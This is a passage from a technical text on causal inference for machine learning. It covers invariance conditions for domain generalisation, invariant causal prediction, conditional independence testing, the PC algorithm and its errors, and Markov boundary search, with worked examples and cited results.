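The corresponding figures are 31% at hospital 1 and 86% at hospital 2. P(Y | V) differs across all three hospitals, but we can calculate it for the new one without data from there. Researchers call such a quantity transportable. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) extend the idea to choosing actions, using data from other environments to bound each action's reward in a new one.

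Differences between domains are distinct from interventions. *Characterizing and learning multi-domain causal structures from observational and experimental data* (Li, Jaber and Bareinboim, 2024) considers experiments on bonobos whose results are meant to apply to humans. The two species' kidneys work differently whether or not anyone edits a gene, so the diagram needs separate nodes for the species and the edit.

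### Objects, domains and causal features

An image classifier computes a representation φ(X) from the image X and bases its prediction on it. A popular training approach made φ(X) have the same distribution in every domain D within each class Y, φ(X) ⊥ D | Y. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma used a domain node to argue that this is the wrong condition.

In their graph, the object O is the particular item or person in the image. The causal features X_C, such as shape, depend only on the object and determine the label Y. The domain-dependent features X_A, such as orientation, depend on both the object and the domain D. The equations are

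O = g_O(Y_true, U_O, U_OD)
X_C = g_C(O)
X_A = g_A(D, O, U_A)
X = g_X(X_C, X_A, U_X)
Y = h(X_C, U_Y)

Y_true is the object's true class, and Y is the label somebody assigned, which may be wrong. The noise term U_OD is correlated with D, because some objects may be more common in some domains than in others. We can draw this as O ↔ D.

Every path from Y to D starts with Y ← X_C. This arrow leaves X_C, so X_C is not a collider on any of these paths, and conditioning on it blocks them all. Therefore Y ⊥ D | X_C, and a classifier that used exactly the causal features could apply the same rule in every domain.

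Four paths join X_C and D.

| Path | Given O | Given Y |
|---|---|---|
| X_C ← O ↔ D | O blocks it | open |
| X_C ← O → X_A ← D | O and X_A block it | X_A blocks it |
| X_C → X ← X_A ← D | X blocks it | X blocks it |
| X_C → X ← X_A ← O ↔ D | X and O block it | X blocks it |

So X_C ⊥ D | O, but X_C and D are d-connected given Y. For example, if people in one country write their sevens with a bar, a digit's shape is informative about the country even among sevens. Training a representation to satisfy φ(X) ⊥ D | Y would therefore penalise the causal features. Requiring φ(X) ⊥ D without conditioning has the same problem, because the path through O is open then too.

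The true class may also be correlated with D, which adds two paths that O also blocks. If this is the only correlation, so that domains differ in how common the classes are but not in the objects within each class, conditioning on Y_true does separate X_C from D. The condition that class-conditional methods impose on X_C is correct under that narrower assumption.

Mahajan and colleagues say in their appendix that their d-separation results hold whether Y or Y_true is the label. This is wrong for Y ⊥ D | X_C when the label is Y_true. On the path Y_true → O ↔ D, O is a collider and X_C is its descendant, so conditioning on X_C connects the true class to the domain. P(Y_true | X_C) can therefore vary between domains, as it does in the example of the two hospitals with different prevalence.

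### What each claim requires

Mahajan and colleagues cite the perfect-map assumption, although their independencies follow from the Markov condition alone. Each of their other two claims requires one dependence.

| Claim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Y ⊥ D \| X_C | Markov condition |
| X_C ⊥ D \| O | Markov condition |
| X_C depends on O | Objects differ in their causal features |
| X_C depends on D given Y | Within some class, the mix of causal features differs between domains |

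If the mix of causal features within each class happens to be the same everywhere, X_C satisfies the class-conditional condition despite the open path.

The graph is not a perfect map of any distribution that its equations generate. X_C is a deterministic function of O, so it is constant given O, and therefore X_C ⊥ Y | O. But the arrow X_C → Y d-connects the two variables whatever we condition on. This is one of the deterministic failures of faithfulness discussed earlier, and it doesn't affect the four claims because none of them relies on full faithfulness.

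### A representation that satisfies the condition and fails

A numerical counterexample in the same paper shows that φ(X) ⊥ D | Y does not guarantee good predictions. Each input has two features, x₁ = x_C + α and x₂ = α, where α depends only on the domain. The label is 1 if x_C ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Within each class, x_C is uniform over the range shown.

| Domain | α | x_C, class 1 | x_C, class 0 | x₁, class 1 | x₁, class 0 |
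|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In the training domains, x₁ has the same distribution within each class, so φ(X) = x₁ satisfies the class-conditional condition. Predicting class 1 when x₁ ≥ 1.5 gives 100% accuracy there. In the new domain, this rule classifies all of class 0 correctly but only a quarter of class 1, or 62.5% overall if the classes are equally common. Any other threshold that is perfect in training gives between 50% and 75% in the new domain. The representation x₁ − x₂ recovers x_C and allows perfect classification in all three domains, although it violates the class-conditional condition.

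Testing the better condition, Y ⊥ D | φ(X), on the training data would not have ruled out x₁ either, because in both training domains x₁ values from 2 to 4 always mean class 1 and values from −1 to 1 always mean class 0. Comparing views of the same object would have ruled it out, because for an object with a fixed x_C, x₁ rises by 1 between the two domains while x₁ − x₂ stays the same.

In the example, the domain affects x₁ through α, but x_C shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two effects cancel. A perfect map of the training data would rule this out, so the assumption that Mahajan and colleagues cite excludes their own counterexample. The counterexample is still important because training can produce such cancellations. If x_C had shifted by only 0.5, then x₁ − 0.5 × x₂ would have had the same distribution in both domains. Such combinations would be rare among features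 picked at random, but a training procedure that rewards φ(X) ⊥ D | Y searches for them.

### Matching objects across domains

No amount of data on X, Y, D and O can identify X_C uniquely. For example, if X_C is a number, doubling it and adjusting the functions g_X and h leaves the observed variables unchanged. Mahajan and colleagues therefore used the condition X_C ⊥ D | O to constrain the representation. They penalised the distance between representations of the same object in different domains, and kept the usual classification loss because a constant representation would also make this distance zero.

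If nobody has recorded which images show the same object, the MatchDG algorithm starts by pairing random images of the same class from different domains. It learns a representation that brings paired images closer together than images of different classes, pairs each image with its nearest neighbour of the same class, and repeats these two steps. It then trains the classifier with the final pairs.

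The results date from 2021 and concern small networks, so they are mainly of historical interest. One test used synthetic data with two features. The first predicted the label linearly, but noise replaced it for 0% of the points in one training domain, 10% in the other, and 100% in the test domain. The second feature's range consisted of seven slabs with alternating labels, in the same pattern in every domain. Ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy in the test domain, and three class-conditional methods reached between 55.9% and 64.7%. Matching points from the same slab reached 77.8%, but this method received the slab numbers as extra information.

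The slabs had the same distribution in both training domains, so the causal feature satisfied the class-conditional condition here. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the linear feature first because it is simpler, and kept it because a slight shift made it satisfy the condition too.

In another test, each domain contained handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle, and the test angles were 0° and 90°.

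| Training angles | Ordinary training | MatchDG | True matches known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 69.7% | 80.4% |

Results on chest X-rays were mixed. A version of MatchDG that also matched each image with altered copies of itself raised accuracy from 55.1% to 64.3% on one test collection. On another, it scored 60.6%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training and 64.4% for a competing method.

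Perfect matching does not guarantee success either. If a network is trained on images at two angles, it could learn to rotate images from one angle to the other. Its representations would match exactly, but it would fail at a third angle. Mahajan and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that the domain's effect on an object is partly random.

### Inferring causes from invariance

So far we have started from a graph and derived invariances. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, go in the other direction. Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for the direct causes of Y among a set of candidate variables:

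1. For every subset S of the candidates, test whether P(Y | S) is the same in all domains.
2. Output the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

If each test wrongly rejects a true invariance at most 5% of the time, the output contains only parents of Y with probability at least 95%. This is because the full set of parents is invariant as long as the domain does not act on Y directly and no hidden cause connects Y with the other variables. The full set therefore passes its test with probability at least 95%, and when it passes, the output cannot contain any other variable.

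The guarantee does not require faithfulness, because a cancellation that lets an additional subset pass can only shrink the output. The method also doesn't require knowing which variables differ between the domains.

However, the output is often incomplete or empty. With a single domain, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method returns nothing. The table shows the results for four small graphs, assuming faithfulness and unlimited data.

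| Graph | Subsets that pass | Output | Parent of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → X₁ → Y → X₂ | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₁ → Y → X₂ ← D | empty set, {X₁} | nothing | X₁ |
| D → X₁ → X₂ → Y | {X₁}, {X₂}, {X₁, X₂} | nothing | X₂ |
| D → X₁ → X₂ → Y, with X₂ ↔ Y | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ | X₂ |

In the top row, {X₁, X₂} passes although X₂ is an effect of Y, so an invariant set can include variables that are not causes of Y. In the bottom row, the guarantee fails because of a hidden cause. Conditioning on the parent X₂ alone opens the path D → X₁ → X₂ ↔ Y, and the method returns X₁, an indirect cause. Magliacane uses such a graph to argue that knowing the parents is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting in a new domain. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, any variables returned by such mistakes are still ancestors of Y.

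*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) gives two conditions on the domains. When both hold, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all parents of Y and none of Y's descendants, so the parents are the unique smallest invariant set. None of the four graphs satisfies both conditions, because each has an invariant set that omits a parent of Y or contains a descendant of Y, or has a parent set that is not the smallest invariant set.

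For cases like the third row, *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) describes two remedies. Invariant ancestry search takes the union of all invariant sets that have no smaller invariant subset, which gives the ancestors X₁ and X₂. The paper's own method picks the set with the lowest prediction error among invariant sets that contain no descendants of Y, which gives X₂.

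Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in each of 100 settings. Their method kept the rate of false selections below 5%, while every other method's rate reached at least 40% in some settings. But their method was the best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which relies on non-normal noise.

Testing every subset also takes a lot of computation, because ten candidates have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. For data on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first narrowed the candidates for each gene to ten. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that statistical power can remain limited at moderate sample sizes even when the computation is feasible.

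Adding one variable at a time would take less computation but can fail. In a simulation in *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), one of two true parents by itself gave a less invariant prediction (0.1663) than no variables at all (0.1617), on a measure where lower is better. A greedy search starting with no variables would therefore not add that parent first.

### When invariance guarantees transfer

Predicting in a new domain requires that an invariance we observe in the training domains also holds in the new one, but it doesn't require finding causes. For binary labels, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that, under two assumptions, the training data determine P(Y = 1 | φ(X)) in the new domain if and only if this probability is the same in all training domains.

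Their first assumption, causal mechanistic stability, is that all domains share one causal graph and that any mechanism that stayed the same across the training domains also stays the same in the new one. Suppose we have photographs of cats and dogs taken in the same room in spring and summer, and want to classify photographs taken there in autumn. If people responded to darkness by switching on the lights in the same way in both seasons, the assumption requires that they do so in autumn too, but it allows the amount of daylight to change.

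This assumption alone gives the "only if" part. It allows the new domain to be identical to any training domain, so if the probabilities differ across training domains, the data cannot determine which probability applies.

The "if" part also needs r-faithfulness, a version of the faithfulness assumption for representations. It requires every invariance of P(Y = 1 | φ(X)) across the training domains to come from a d-separation in the selection diagram, after adding a node for what φ(X) reveals about the features. This rules out invariances like the one in the two-feature example, where P(Y | x₁) was the same in both training domains only because of how the ranges of x_C and α lined up, and changed in the third domain. The example also violates a background assumption of the theorem, that every combination of values has positive probability.

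R-faithfulness is harder to justify than ordinary faithfulness. The argument that unfaithful distributions are rare relies on a graph having finitely many independence statements, but a continuous input has infinitely many possible representations. Even if each representation is unlikely to be invariant by accident, some may well be, and training that searches for invariance may find them.

Causal mechanistic stability is also a demanding assumption. It is similar to the assumption that features invariant in the training domains remain invariant in the new one, which Magliacane calls strong. For example, a new type of scanner can change a mechanism that all the training hospitals shared.

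As in the three-hospital example, a researcher who knows the selection diagram can do better than look for invariance. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim simulated a similar case with four features and two training domains. The best invariant representation used only one feature, a cause of Y. A predictor that combined mechanisms from both domains could also use non-causal features, and its error was clearly lower as the training data grew. Ordinary training on the pooled data did only slightly better than guessing. The combined predictor's advantage depends on knowing which mechanisms differ between which domains, including the new domain, where there are no data to check this.

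## Checking the conditions against data and learning a graph from them

The conditions derived so far, including those for invariance across domains, are conditional independencies, so an analyst can test them on data. These tests rely on the Markov condition but not on faithfulness, which is required at nearly every step of learning a graph from the results.

### Testing the implied independencies

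Five statements imply every d-separation in the earlier six-variable graph, but some of the five, such as E ⊥ {A, B, C, F} | D, involve several variables, and most software tests one pair at a time. Using the semi-graphoid rules, we can replace the example above with E ⊥ A | D, E ⊥ B | {A, D}, E ⊥ C | {A, B, D} and E ⊥ F | {A, B, C, D}. Splitting the whole list this way gives nine pairwise statements, one for each missing arrow.

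For each statement, a test produces a p-value, the probability that data would show at least as strong a sign of dependence if the variables were in fact independent. Analysts conventionally reject independence when the p-value is below 0.05. If the relationships are linear and the noise is normal, the usual choice is Fisher's z-test, which converts the partial correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) × √(n − k − 3),

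where n is the number of observations and k the number of conditioning variables. Under independence, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Suppose that 400 observations give a partial correlation of 0.12 between B and C given A and F. Then z = 2.40 and the p-value is about 0.017.

On its own, this result would lead us to reject the graph. But if we run nine independent tests at the 5% level, a correct graph fails at least one of them 37% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0056 here, so we would not reject the graph.

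Other kinds of data require other tests. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) sorts the common tests into six families: the four in the table, tests based on nearest neighbours, and tests based on machine learning.

| Family | How it works | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Correlates two variables after linear adjustment for the others | Curved relationships |
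| Contingency table | Compares counts within each combination of conditioning values | Too few observations per combination |
| Regression | Predicts both variables from the conditioning set and correlates the errors | Poor predictions, or dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated |
| Kernel | Looks for correlations between many nonlinear functions of the variables after adjustment | Poor adjustment, or a badly chosen kernel |

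A conditional independence test can give strong evidence for a wrong conclusion when its assumptions don't fit the data. Let Z be normally distributed with variance 1, and let X and Y each equal Z² plus independent noise of variance 1. X and Y are independent given Z, but their partial correlation given Z is 0.67 because a linear adjustment for Z removes nothing. Contingency tables avoid this problem, but the data they need grows quickly with the number of conditioning variables. Eight two-valued conditioning variables have 256 combinations, so 1,000 observations leave about four per combination.

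If a suitable test rejects an implied independence, the graph is wrong or incomplete, whether or not faithfulness holds. A passed test is much less informative. With 100 observations, a test at the 5% level misses a correlation of 0.1 about five times out of six, and the Bonferroni correction makes misses more frequent. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables passes every check because it implies no independencies.

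As an alternative to independence tests, *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) uses unusual events to test whether a proposed graph is the true one. Its tests based on conditional outlier scores limit false rejections for any graph without cycles.

### Why no test works for every distribution

A test's level is the highest probability that it rejects a true independence, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), Shah and Peters considered all distributions of X, Y and Z that have a joint density. They proved that if a test has a level of 5% over all the conditionally independent ones, its power against every dependent one is at most 5%, which is the power of a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

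A simplified example shows why. Suppose X and Y are fair coins that always match, and Z is a random number between 0 and 1 unrelated to them. X and Y are dependent given Z. Now change the thirtieth decimal of Z so that it is even when X is heads and odd when X is tails. The exact value of Z now determines X, so Y adds no information about X, and X ⊥ Y | Z holds. A test that rarely rejects independence after this change will also rarely reject it before, because the data look the same. A test that inspected the thirtieth decimal would fail if we altered the fortieth instead.

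Testing becomes possible again once we rule out such distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, reviews three ways to do so:

- **Discrete conditioning variables.** If Z takes separate values, such as blood groups, we can run an ordinary independence test within each value.
- **A known distribution of X given Z.** In an experiment that assigns treatment by a known rule, we can repeatedly redraw X from that rule and check whether the real data look unusual by comparison.
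- **Smoothness.** If the distribution of X and Y changes only gradually with Z, we can compare observations with similar values of Z.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) adds parametric models and restrictions on the shape of the distribution, and notes that the difficulty extends beyond purely continuous data.

Of the invariance conditions from the previous section, the class-conditional condition φ(X) ⊥ D | Y is comparatively easy to test because the class label Y takes only a few values. The better-motivated condition Y ⊥ D | φ(X) is harder to test. The representation φ(X) is usually continuous, so the test needs a further assumption such as smoothness.

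Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the one Shah and Peters required. For each conditionally independent distribution, the error rate eventually falls to 5%, but the necessary sample size may differ without limit between distributions. Two published arguments implied that such a test could eventually detect every dependence, but both proofs had errors. Sutherland proved that no such test can, because there is always some dependent distribution against which its power stays arbitrarily close to 5%, however large the sample grows. This result is less restrictive than the original theorem, since such a test can still have more than 5% power against every dependence and detect all those above a chosen strength.

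Tests fail on ordinary data for reasons other than hidden decimals. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, traced false rejections by a popular kernel test to errors in adjusting for the conditioning variable Z. They also found that a well-chosen kernel for Z is necessary for good power but tends to increase false rejections. Before concluding from a rejection that the graph is wrong, an analyst should therefore check how well the adjustment worked, for example on simulated data in which the independence holds.

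### Listing the tests when variables are hidden

With hidden common causes, the usual list can contain statements that nobody can test. Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, in *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies*, give an example with the arrows A → B → C → D → H, B → E and C → F. One hidden variable affects C and H, and another affects D and H. If we could measure all nine variables, the graph would imply 9,929 independencies, and nine tests would cover them. With the two causes hidden, it implies 753 independencies among the other seven variables, and five tests suffice:

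- C ⊥ A | B
- D ⊥ {A, B} | C
- E ⊥ {A, C, D} | B
- F ⊥ {A, B, D, E} | C
- H ⊥ {A, E, F} | {B, C, D}

The last statement replaces one that would have conditioned on both hidden causes. We condition instead on C and D, which share those causes with H, and on the parents of C and D. Conditioning on C opens the path B → C ↔ H, but conditioning on B stops that path from connecting H to A or E.

Discarding the untestable statements would not work. Only the statements about E and F would remain, and data from a graph whose single arrow is H → A would satisfy both but violate the last statement above.

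Hidden causes can make even the shortest list long. Jeong and colleagues show that its length is at most proportional to n × 2ˢ, where n is the number of variables and s is the size of the largest group connected by double-headed arrows. Their algorithm outputs the statements one by one, and the time between statements grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. In their experiments, it finished within an hour on many graphs with up to 80 variables but ran out of time on some with 70.

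They also tested an expert's graph of 11 signalling molecules on data from 853 cells. Seven of the ten implied independencies had p-values above 0.05. Under the usual convention, where independence is the null hypothesis, the other three failed. But the paper describes the null hypothesis as dependence, so it is unclear whether three or seven failed. Ten independent tests would produce three or more false rejections only about 1% of the time, so under either reading the result supports their suggestion that the graph may need revision. Researchers often use this graph as the correct answer when they evaluate learning algorithms.

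### Learning a graph with the PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns test results into a graph. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes and proceeds as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. For each joined pair, test independence given sets of their current neighbours, starting with the empty set and then increasing the size. At the first independence, delete the line and record the conditioning set.
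3. Find every pair of unjoined variables that share a neighbour. If the recorded set for the pair omits the neighbour, make it a collider by pointing both lines at it.
4. Direct any further line for which the opposite direction would create a cycle or another such collider.

Suppose the data come from four equations:

A = U_A
B = A + U_B
C = B + U_C
D = A + C + U_D

The noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The true graph is therefore A → B → C → D plus the arrow A → D. Of the 24 possible pairwise statements, only A ⊥ C | B and B ⊥ D | {A, C} hold. With perfect tests, the algorithm runs like this.

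| Result | Action | Needs faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair is dependent without conditioning | Keep all six lines | no |
| A ⊥ C \| B | Delete A–C | yes |
| B ⊥ D \| {A, C} | Delete B–D | yes |
| D is not in the set that separated A from C | Direct A → D ← C | yes |
| B is in that set | Rule out a collider at B | yes |
| A and C are in the set that separated B from D | Rule out colliders at A and C | yes |
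| The other four pairs stay dependent in every test | Keep their lines | no, if the deletions were correct |

Each deletion assumes that an arrow would have produced a dependence. Inferring the collider at D also requires faithfulness. If D were not a collider, the path A – D – C would be open given B, so A and C would be d-connected. They tested as independent given B, which rules out that graph only if d-connection implies dependence.

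Step 4 adds nothing here, so the lines A–B and B–C have no direction. Three of the 543 possible graphs on four variables remain. All three contain A → D ← C, and their other arrows form A → B → C, A ← B → C or A ← B ← C. They have the same d-separations, so they form an equivalence class, and no independence test can distinguish them. In general, two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unjoined variables.

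We can distinguish the three graphs by intervening on B, even though the tests cannot tell them apart. Only C and its effects respond in the first graph, both A and C respond in the second, and only A and its effects respond in the third.

If hidden common causes are possible, researchers can use a related algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference). As Averin and colleagues explain, it puts a circle at the end of a line in the graph when the independencies do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there.

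### How one wrong result spreads

*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2026) uses the same graph but changes the last equation to D = 2A − 2C + U_D. The two effects of A on D cancel, so the algorithm deletes A–D in its first round of tests. It later deletes A–C and B–D as before, leaving A – B – C – D. The collider at D is also lost, because A and D are no longer joined. Every graph in the resulting class implies that changing A while holding C fixed leaves D unchanged, but D actually rises by two for each unit of A.

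A wrong deletion can also create a false line. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which X₁ affects X₂, and both affect X₃ and X₄. If the direct effects of X₁ on X₃ and X₄ cancel its indirect effects through X₂, PC deletes the lines X₁–X₃ and X₁–X₄. Separating X₃ from X₄ requires conditioning on both X₁ and X₂. PC never runs that test because X₁ is no longer a neighbour of X₃ or X₄, so it keeps a false line between X₃ and X₄.

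Errors in direction can spread further. Suppose six variables, X₁ to X₆, are linked in a row, and the algorithm finds one collider at X₃ and another at X₆, each between two variables outside the row. The first collider forces every line from X₃ to X₆ to point right, and the second forces the same lines to point left. If the collider at X₃ is the mistake, the arrows X₃ → X₂ → X₁ may also be wrong, even though there is no conflict over their direction.

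Running more tests does not necessarily make the learned graph more accurate. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, point out that FCI tests each pair of variables given many sets, and one false finding of independence deletes the line between them. If each test had a 10% chance of missing a real dependence and the errors were independent, 16 tests would wrongly delete the line 81% of the time. A stricter threshold for rejecting independence makes wrongful deletion more likely, because tests then accept independence more often. Ramsey and colleagues therefore start from a graph that maximises a measure of fit and test only sets that would block open paths in it.

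### Detecting errors without the true graph

The test results that PC records allow a partial check of its output without further tests. Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a coherency score, which is the proportion of these results that agree with the learned graph. The score is 1 if every test is correct and all of the algorithm's assumptions hold. In the cancelling example, the score is below 1 because the test found A ⊥ D, but A and D are d-connected in the learned row A – B – C – D.

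How the score changes with sample size can suggest what went wrong. In simulations of the cancelling example, the average score was 0.90 with 50 observations and 0.88 with 10,000. In a chain of three variables with very strong effects, it rose from 0.70 to 1 over the same range. More data corrected the errors in the chain, but the low score in the cancelling example came from a violation of faithfulness. Faltenbacher and colleagues suggest computing the score on increasingly large parts of a real data set to look for the same patterns, but they offer no formal guarantee for this heuristic.

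They also generated 10,400 random graphs with four to nine variables and 1,000 observations each. The more a learned graph differed from the true one, the lower the score was on average. On a standard data set with six features of 392 cars, PC's usual settings produced a graph without visible conflicts, but the score was 0.917. One reason is that fuel economy and engine displacement tested as independent given three different sets, only one of which contained horsepower. Whether horsepower became a collider therefore depended on which set the algorithm tried first.

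A score of 1 does not show that the graph is correct. Suppose both coefficients in the chain A → B → C are 0.2. The correlation between A and C is then about 0.04, which a test with 1,000 observations misses roughly three times out of four. When the test misses it, PC deletes the edge A–C without conditioning on B and orients B as a collider. The resulting graph, A → B ← C, is wrong but agrees with every test that PC ran. Faltenbacher and colleagues report that this error persists in most simulations with 10,000 observations, but by a standard power calculation, a test at the 5% level should miss the dependence only about 3% of the time at that sample size.

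They prove that no method can find more errors from the same tests and output. An error goes undetected exactly when some distribution agrees with all the test results and has the learned graph as a perfect map. Finding such errors requires further tests, knowledge of the subject or an intervention.

### How many tests are necessary

In the worst case, the number of tests PC runs grows exponentially with the largest number of neighbours of any variable. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, showed that the difficulty is instead determined by s, the size of the largest group of variables in which undirected lines join every pair once all determinable directions are known. In the four-variable example, s is 2.

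The Greedy Ancestral Search algorithm needs at most about pᶜˢ tests for p variables, where c is a constant. It saves tests by learning early which variables come before which. If we knew the full causal order, we would need only one test per pair, to check whether the two variables are independent given everything else that precedes the later one.

No algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than 2ˢ − s − 1 tests, some other equivalence class always fits the results equally well. A group of ten variables therefore needs at least 1,013 tests. Each set of up to eight of the ten could be the only one that separates some pair, so if any of these sets is untested, an arrow could still be missing.

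The saving over PC can be large, because s can be 2 even when one variable has almost all the others as neighbours. But these bounds assume perfect tests, so they measure how hard the search is rather than how much data it needs.

### Limiting false positives

Researchers who use a learned graph to choose experiments may prefer missing an arrow to inventing one. For linear models with normal noise, Jahn and colleagues developed a version of PC that limits false positives in finite samples. They define the number of false positives as the smallest number of lines one would have to delete from the learned graph for it to imply only dependences that the true graph also implies. Unlike measures based only on missing and extra lines, this one also counts false colliders.

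The algorithm, m-conservative PC, does not rely on early deletions. It first estimates which pairs are dependent given all other variables and joins them in an undirected graph. It then tests every pair for independence given each set of variables within m steps of either member, corrects for multiple testing, and marks a direction as ambiguous if the results conflict. In the example with X₁ to X₄, it finds that X₃ and X₄ are independent given X₁ and X₂, and correctly leaves them unjoined.

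On average, the proportion of false positives is at most

(Δ + 1) × α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours in the true graph, α is the chosen significance level, and p is the probability that the initial undirected graph misses a line. With Δ = 3 and α = 0.05, the limit is 20% plus p. The guarantee also refers to the best graph among those the output allows, so leaving directions ambiguous makes it easier to satisfy. It needs a much weaker condition than faithfulness, and the condition becomes weaker still as m increases.

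Jahn and colleagues tested how often these assumptions fail by simulating 1,000 linear models with ten variables and comparing test results at α = 0.1 with the true d-separations. Violations of ordinary faithfulness were very common, although the simulation excluded weak arrows before rescaling the variables. Violations of their own condition were already rare at m = 2.

They also used data from a light tunnel, a computer-controlled optical system whose causal graph is known from its construction. The data contained 10,000 observations of five settings and six sensor readings, with some nonlinear relationships. With m = 1, the algorithm's overall balance between false and missed claims was competitive with that of PC and two other methods, but it left many edge directions ambiguous. Intervening on two variables would have resolved most of them.

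Computation time limits the method to small or sparse graphs. With three neighbours per variable on average, the median run time was 0.16 seconds for ten variables, but only one of ten runs with 25 variables finished within five minutes.

### Choosing features with the Markov boundary

We may not need the whole graph to predict a target Y. The Markov boundary of Y is the smallest set of variables that makes Y independent of all the others when we condition on it. If the graph is a perfect map, this set consists of Y's parents, its children and the children's other parents.

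Conditioning on Y's parents, its children, and its children's other parents blocks every path from Y to the rest of the graph. If a path starts with an arrow from a parent into Y, the parent is a non-collider and blocks it. If a path goes to a child and leaves along an arrow out of the child, the child blocks it. The remaining paths go to a child and then back to another of its parents. Conditioning on the child opens these paths at the child, but the other parent is a non-collider and blocks them.

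In the six-variable graph, the boundary of B is {A, C, D}. E depends on B but adds no information about B once we know D. C is independent of B given A, so a method that judges features before including D might discard C. But D is a common effect of B and C, so once we know D, C helps us work out how much of D is due to B.

The Markov condition alone implies that these variables suffice, but showing that all of them are needed requires faithfulness. Without faithfulness, a smaller set may suffice, for example because a parent's arrow has no effect.

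The boundary is unique if every combination of values has positive probability. Suppose M and N are both boundaries, and let S be the set of variables they share. The intersection rule implies that, given S, Y is independent of the variables that are in only one of the two sets. By contraction, Y is independent of everything outside S given S, so S would be a smaller boundary unless M and N were the same set. Without positive probabilities, several boundaries can exist. For example, if two columns contain the same measurement and Y depends on it, either column can belong to a boundary.

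A boundary learned in one domain may not suit another. In the earlier graph X₁ → Y → X₂ ← D, the boundary of Y among the measured features contains X₁ and X₂, but the relationship between Y and X₂ changes between domains. Restricting a model to estimated causes is not a reliable solution either. Nastl and Hardt (2024), discussed by Faltenbacher and colleagues, found no case among 16 data sets in which such a model generalised better to new domains than one trained on all features. This may be due both to errors in finding the causes and to the information lost by leaving out other features.

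Many search methods build the boundary one variable at a time. Grow and Shrink starts with an empty set, adds any variable that depends on Y given the current set, and then removes variables that have become unnecessary. If Y is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, neither coin depends on Y by itself, so the search stops immediately and returns the empty set.

Lee and colleagues fix this with kOMB, an algorithm based on their assumption that a dependence may appear only after conditioning on up to k further variables. It can add several variables at once, and it limits the size of the sets it uses to check whether a dependence disappears, which keeps the number of tests manageable. In simulations with 100 observations, Y recorded whether three coins showed an odd number of ones, with 10% noise. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, Grow and Shrink scored 0.03, while kOMB scored 0.05 with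 k = 1 and 1 with k = 2.

On four standard test networks with 5,000 observations each, Lee and colleagues searched for the boundaries of the ten variables with the most neighbours. The table uses the same scale.

| Network | Best older method | kOMB, k = 1 | kOMB, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Insurance | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Barley | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Mildew | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

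The gains on Alarm and Insurance are small compared with the variation between target variables. On Barley and Mildew, allowing one additional variable helped considerably, but allowing two made the results worse than those of the best older method. Variables in these networks have many possible values, so the larger conditioning sets left too few observations for each combination of values. The search on Barley took 58 seconds with k = 1 and 336 seconds with k = 2, while the older methods took about one second.

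## Imposing the conditions on a trained model

The invariance conditions derived earlier describe the causal features X_C, which are usually unobserved, so to use a condition in training we require the representation φ(X) to satisfy it instead. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the pooled data from all domains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that it therefore exploits every correlation in that data, including those that will not hold in a new domain. A penalty for violating the condition is meant to discourage the model from relying on the latter.

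### From an independence to a penalty

With a penalty, the quantity to minimise becomes

average classification loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For φ(X) ⊥ D | Y, the penalty takes each class and each pair of domains, measures how much the distribution of φ(X) within that class differs between the two domains, and adds up the results.

A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k(u, v), a function that scores how similar two points are, such as exp(−‖u − v‖²). If u and u′ are independent draws from a distribution P, and v and v′ are independent draws from Q, then

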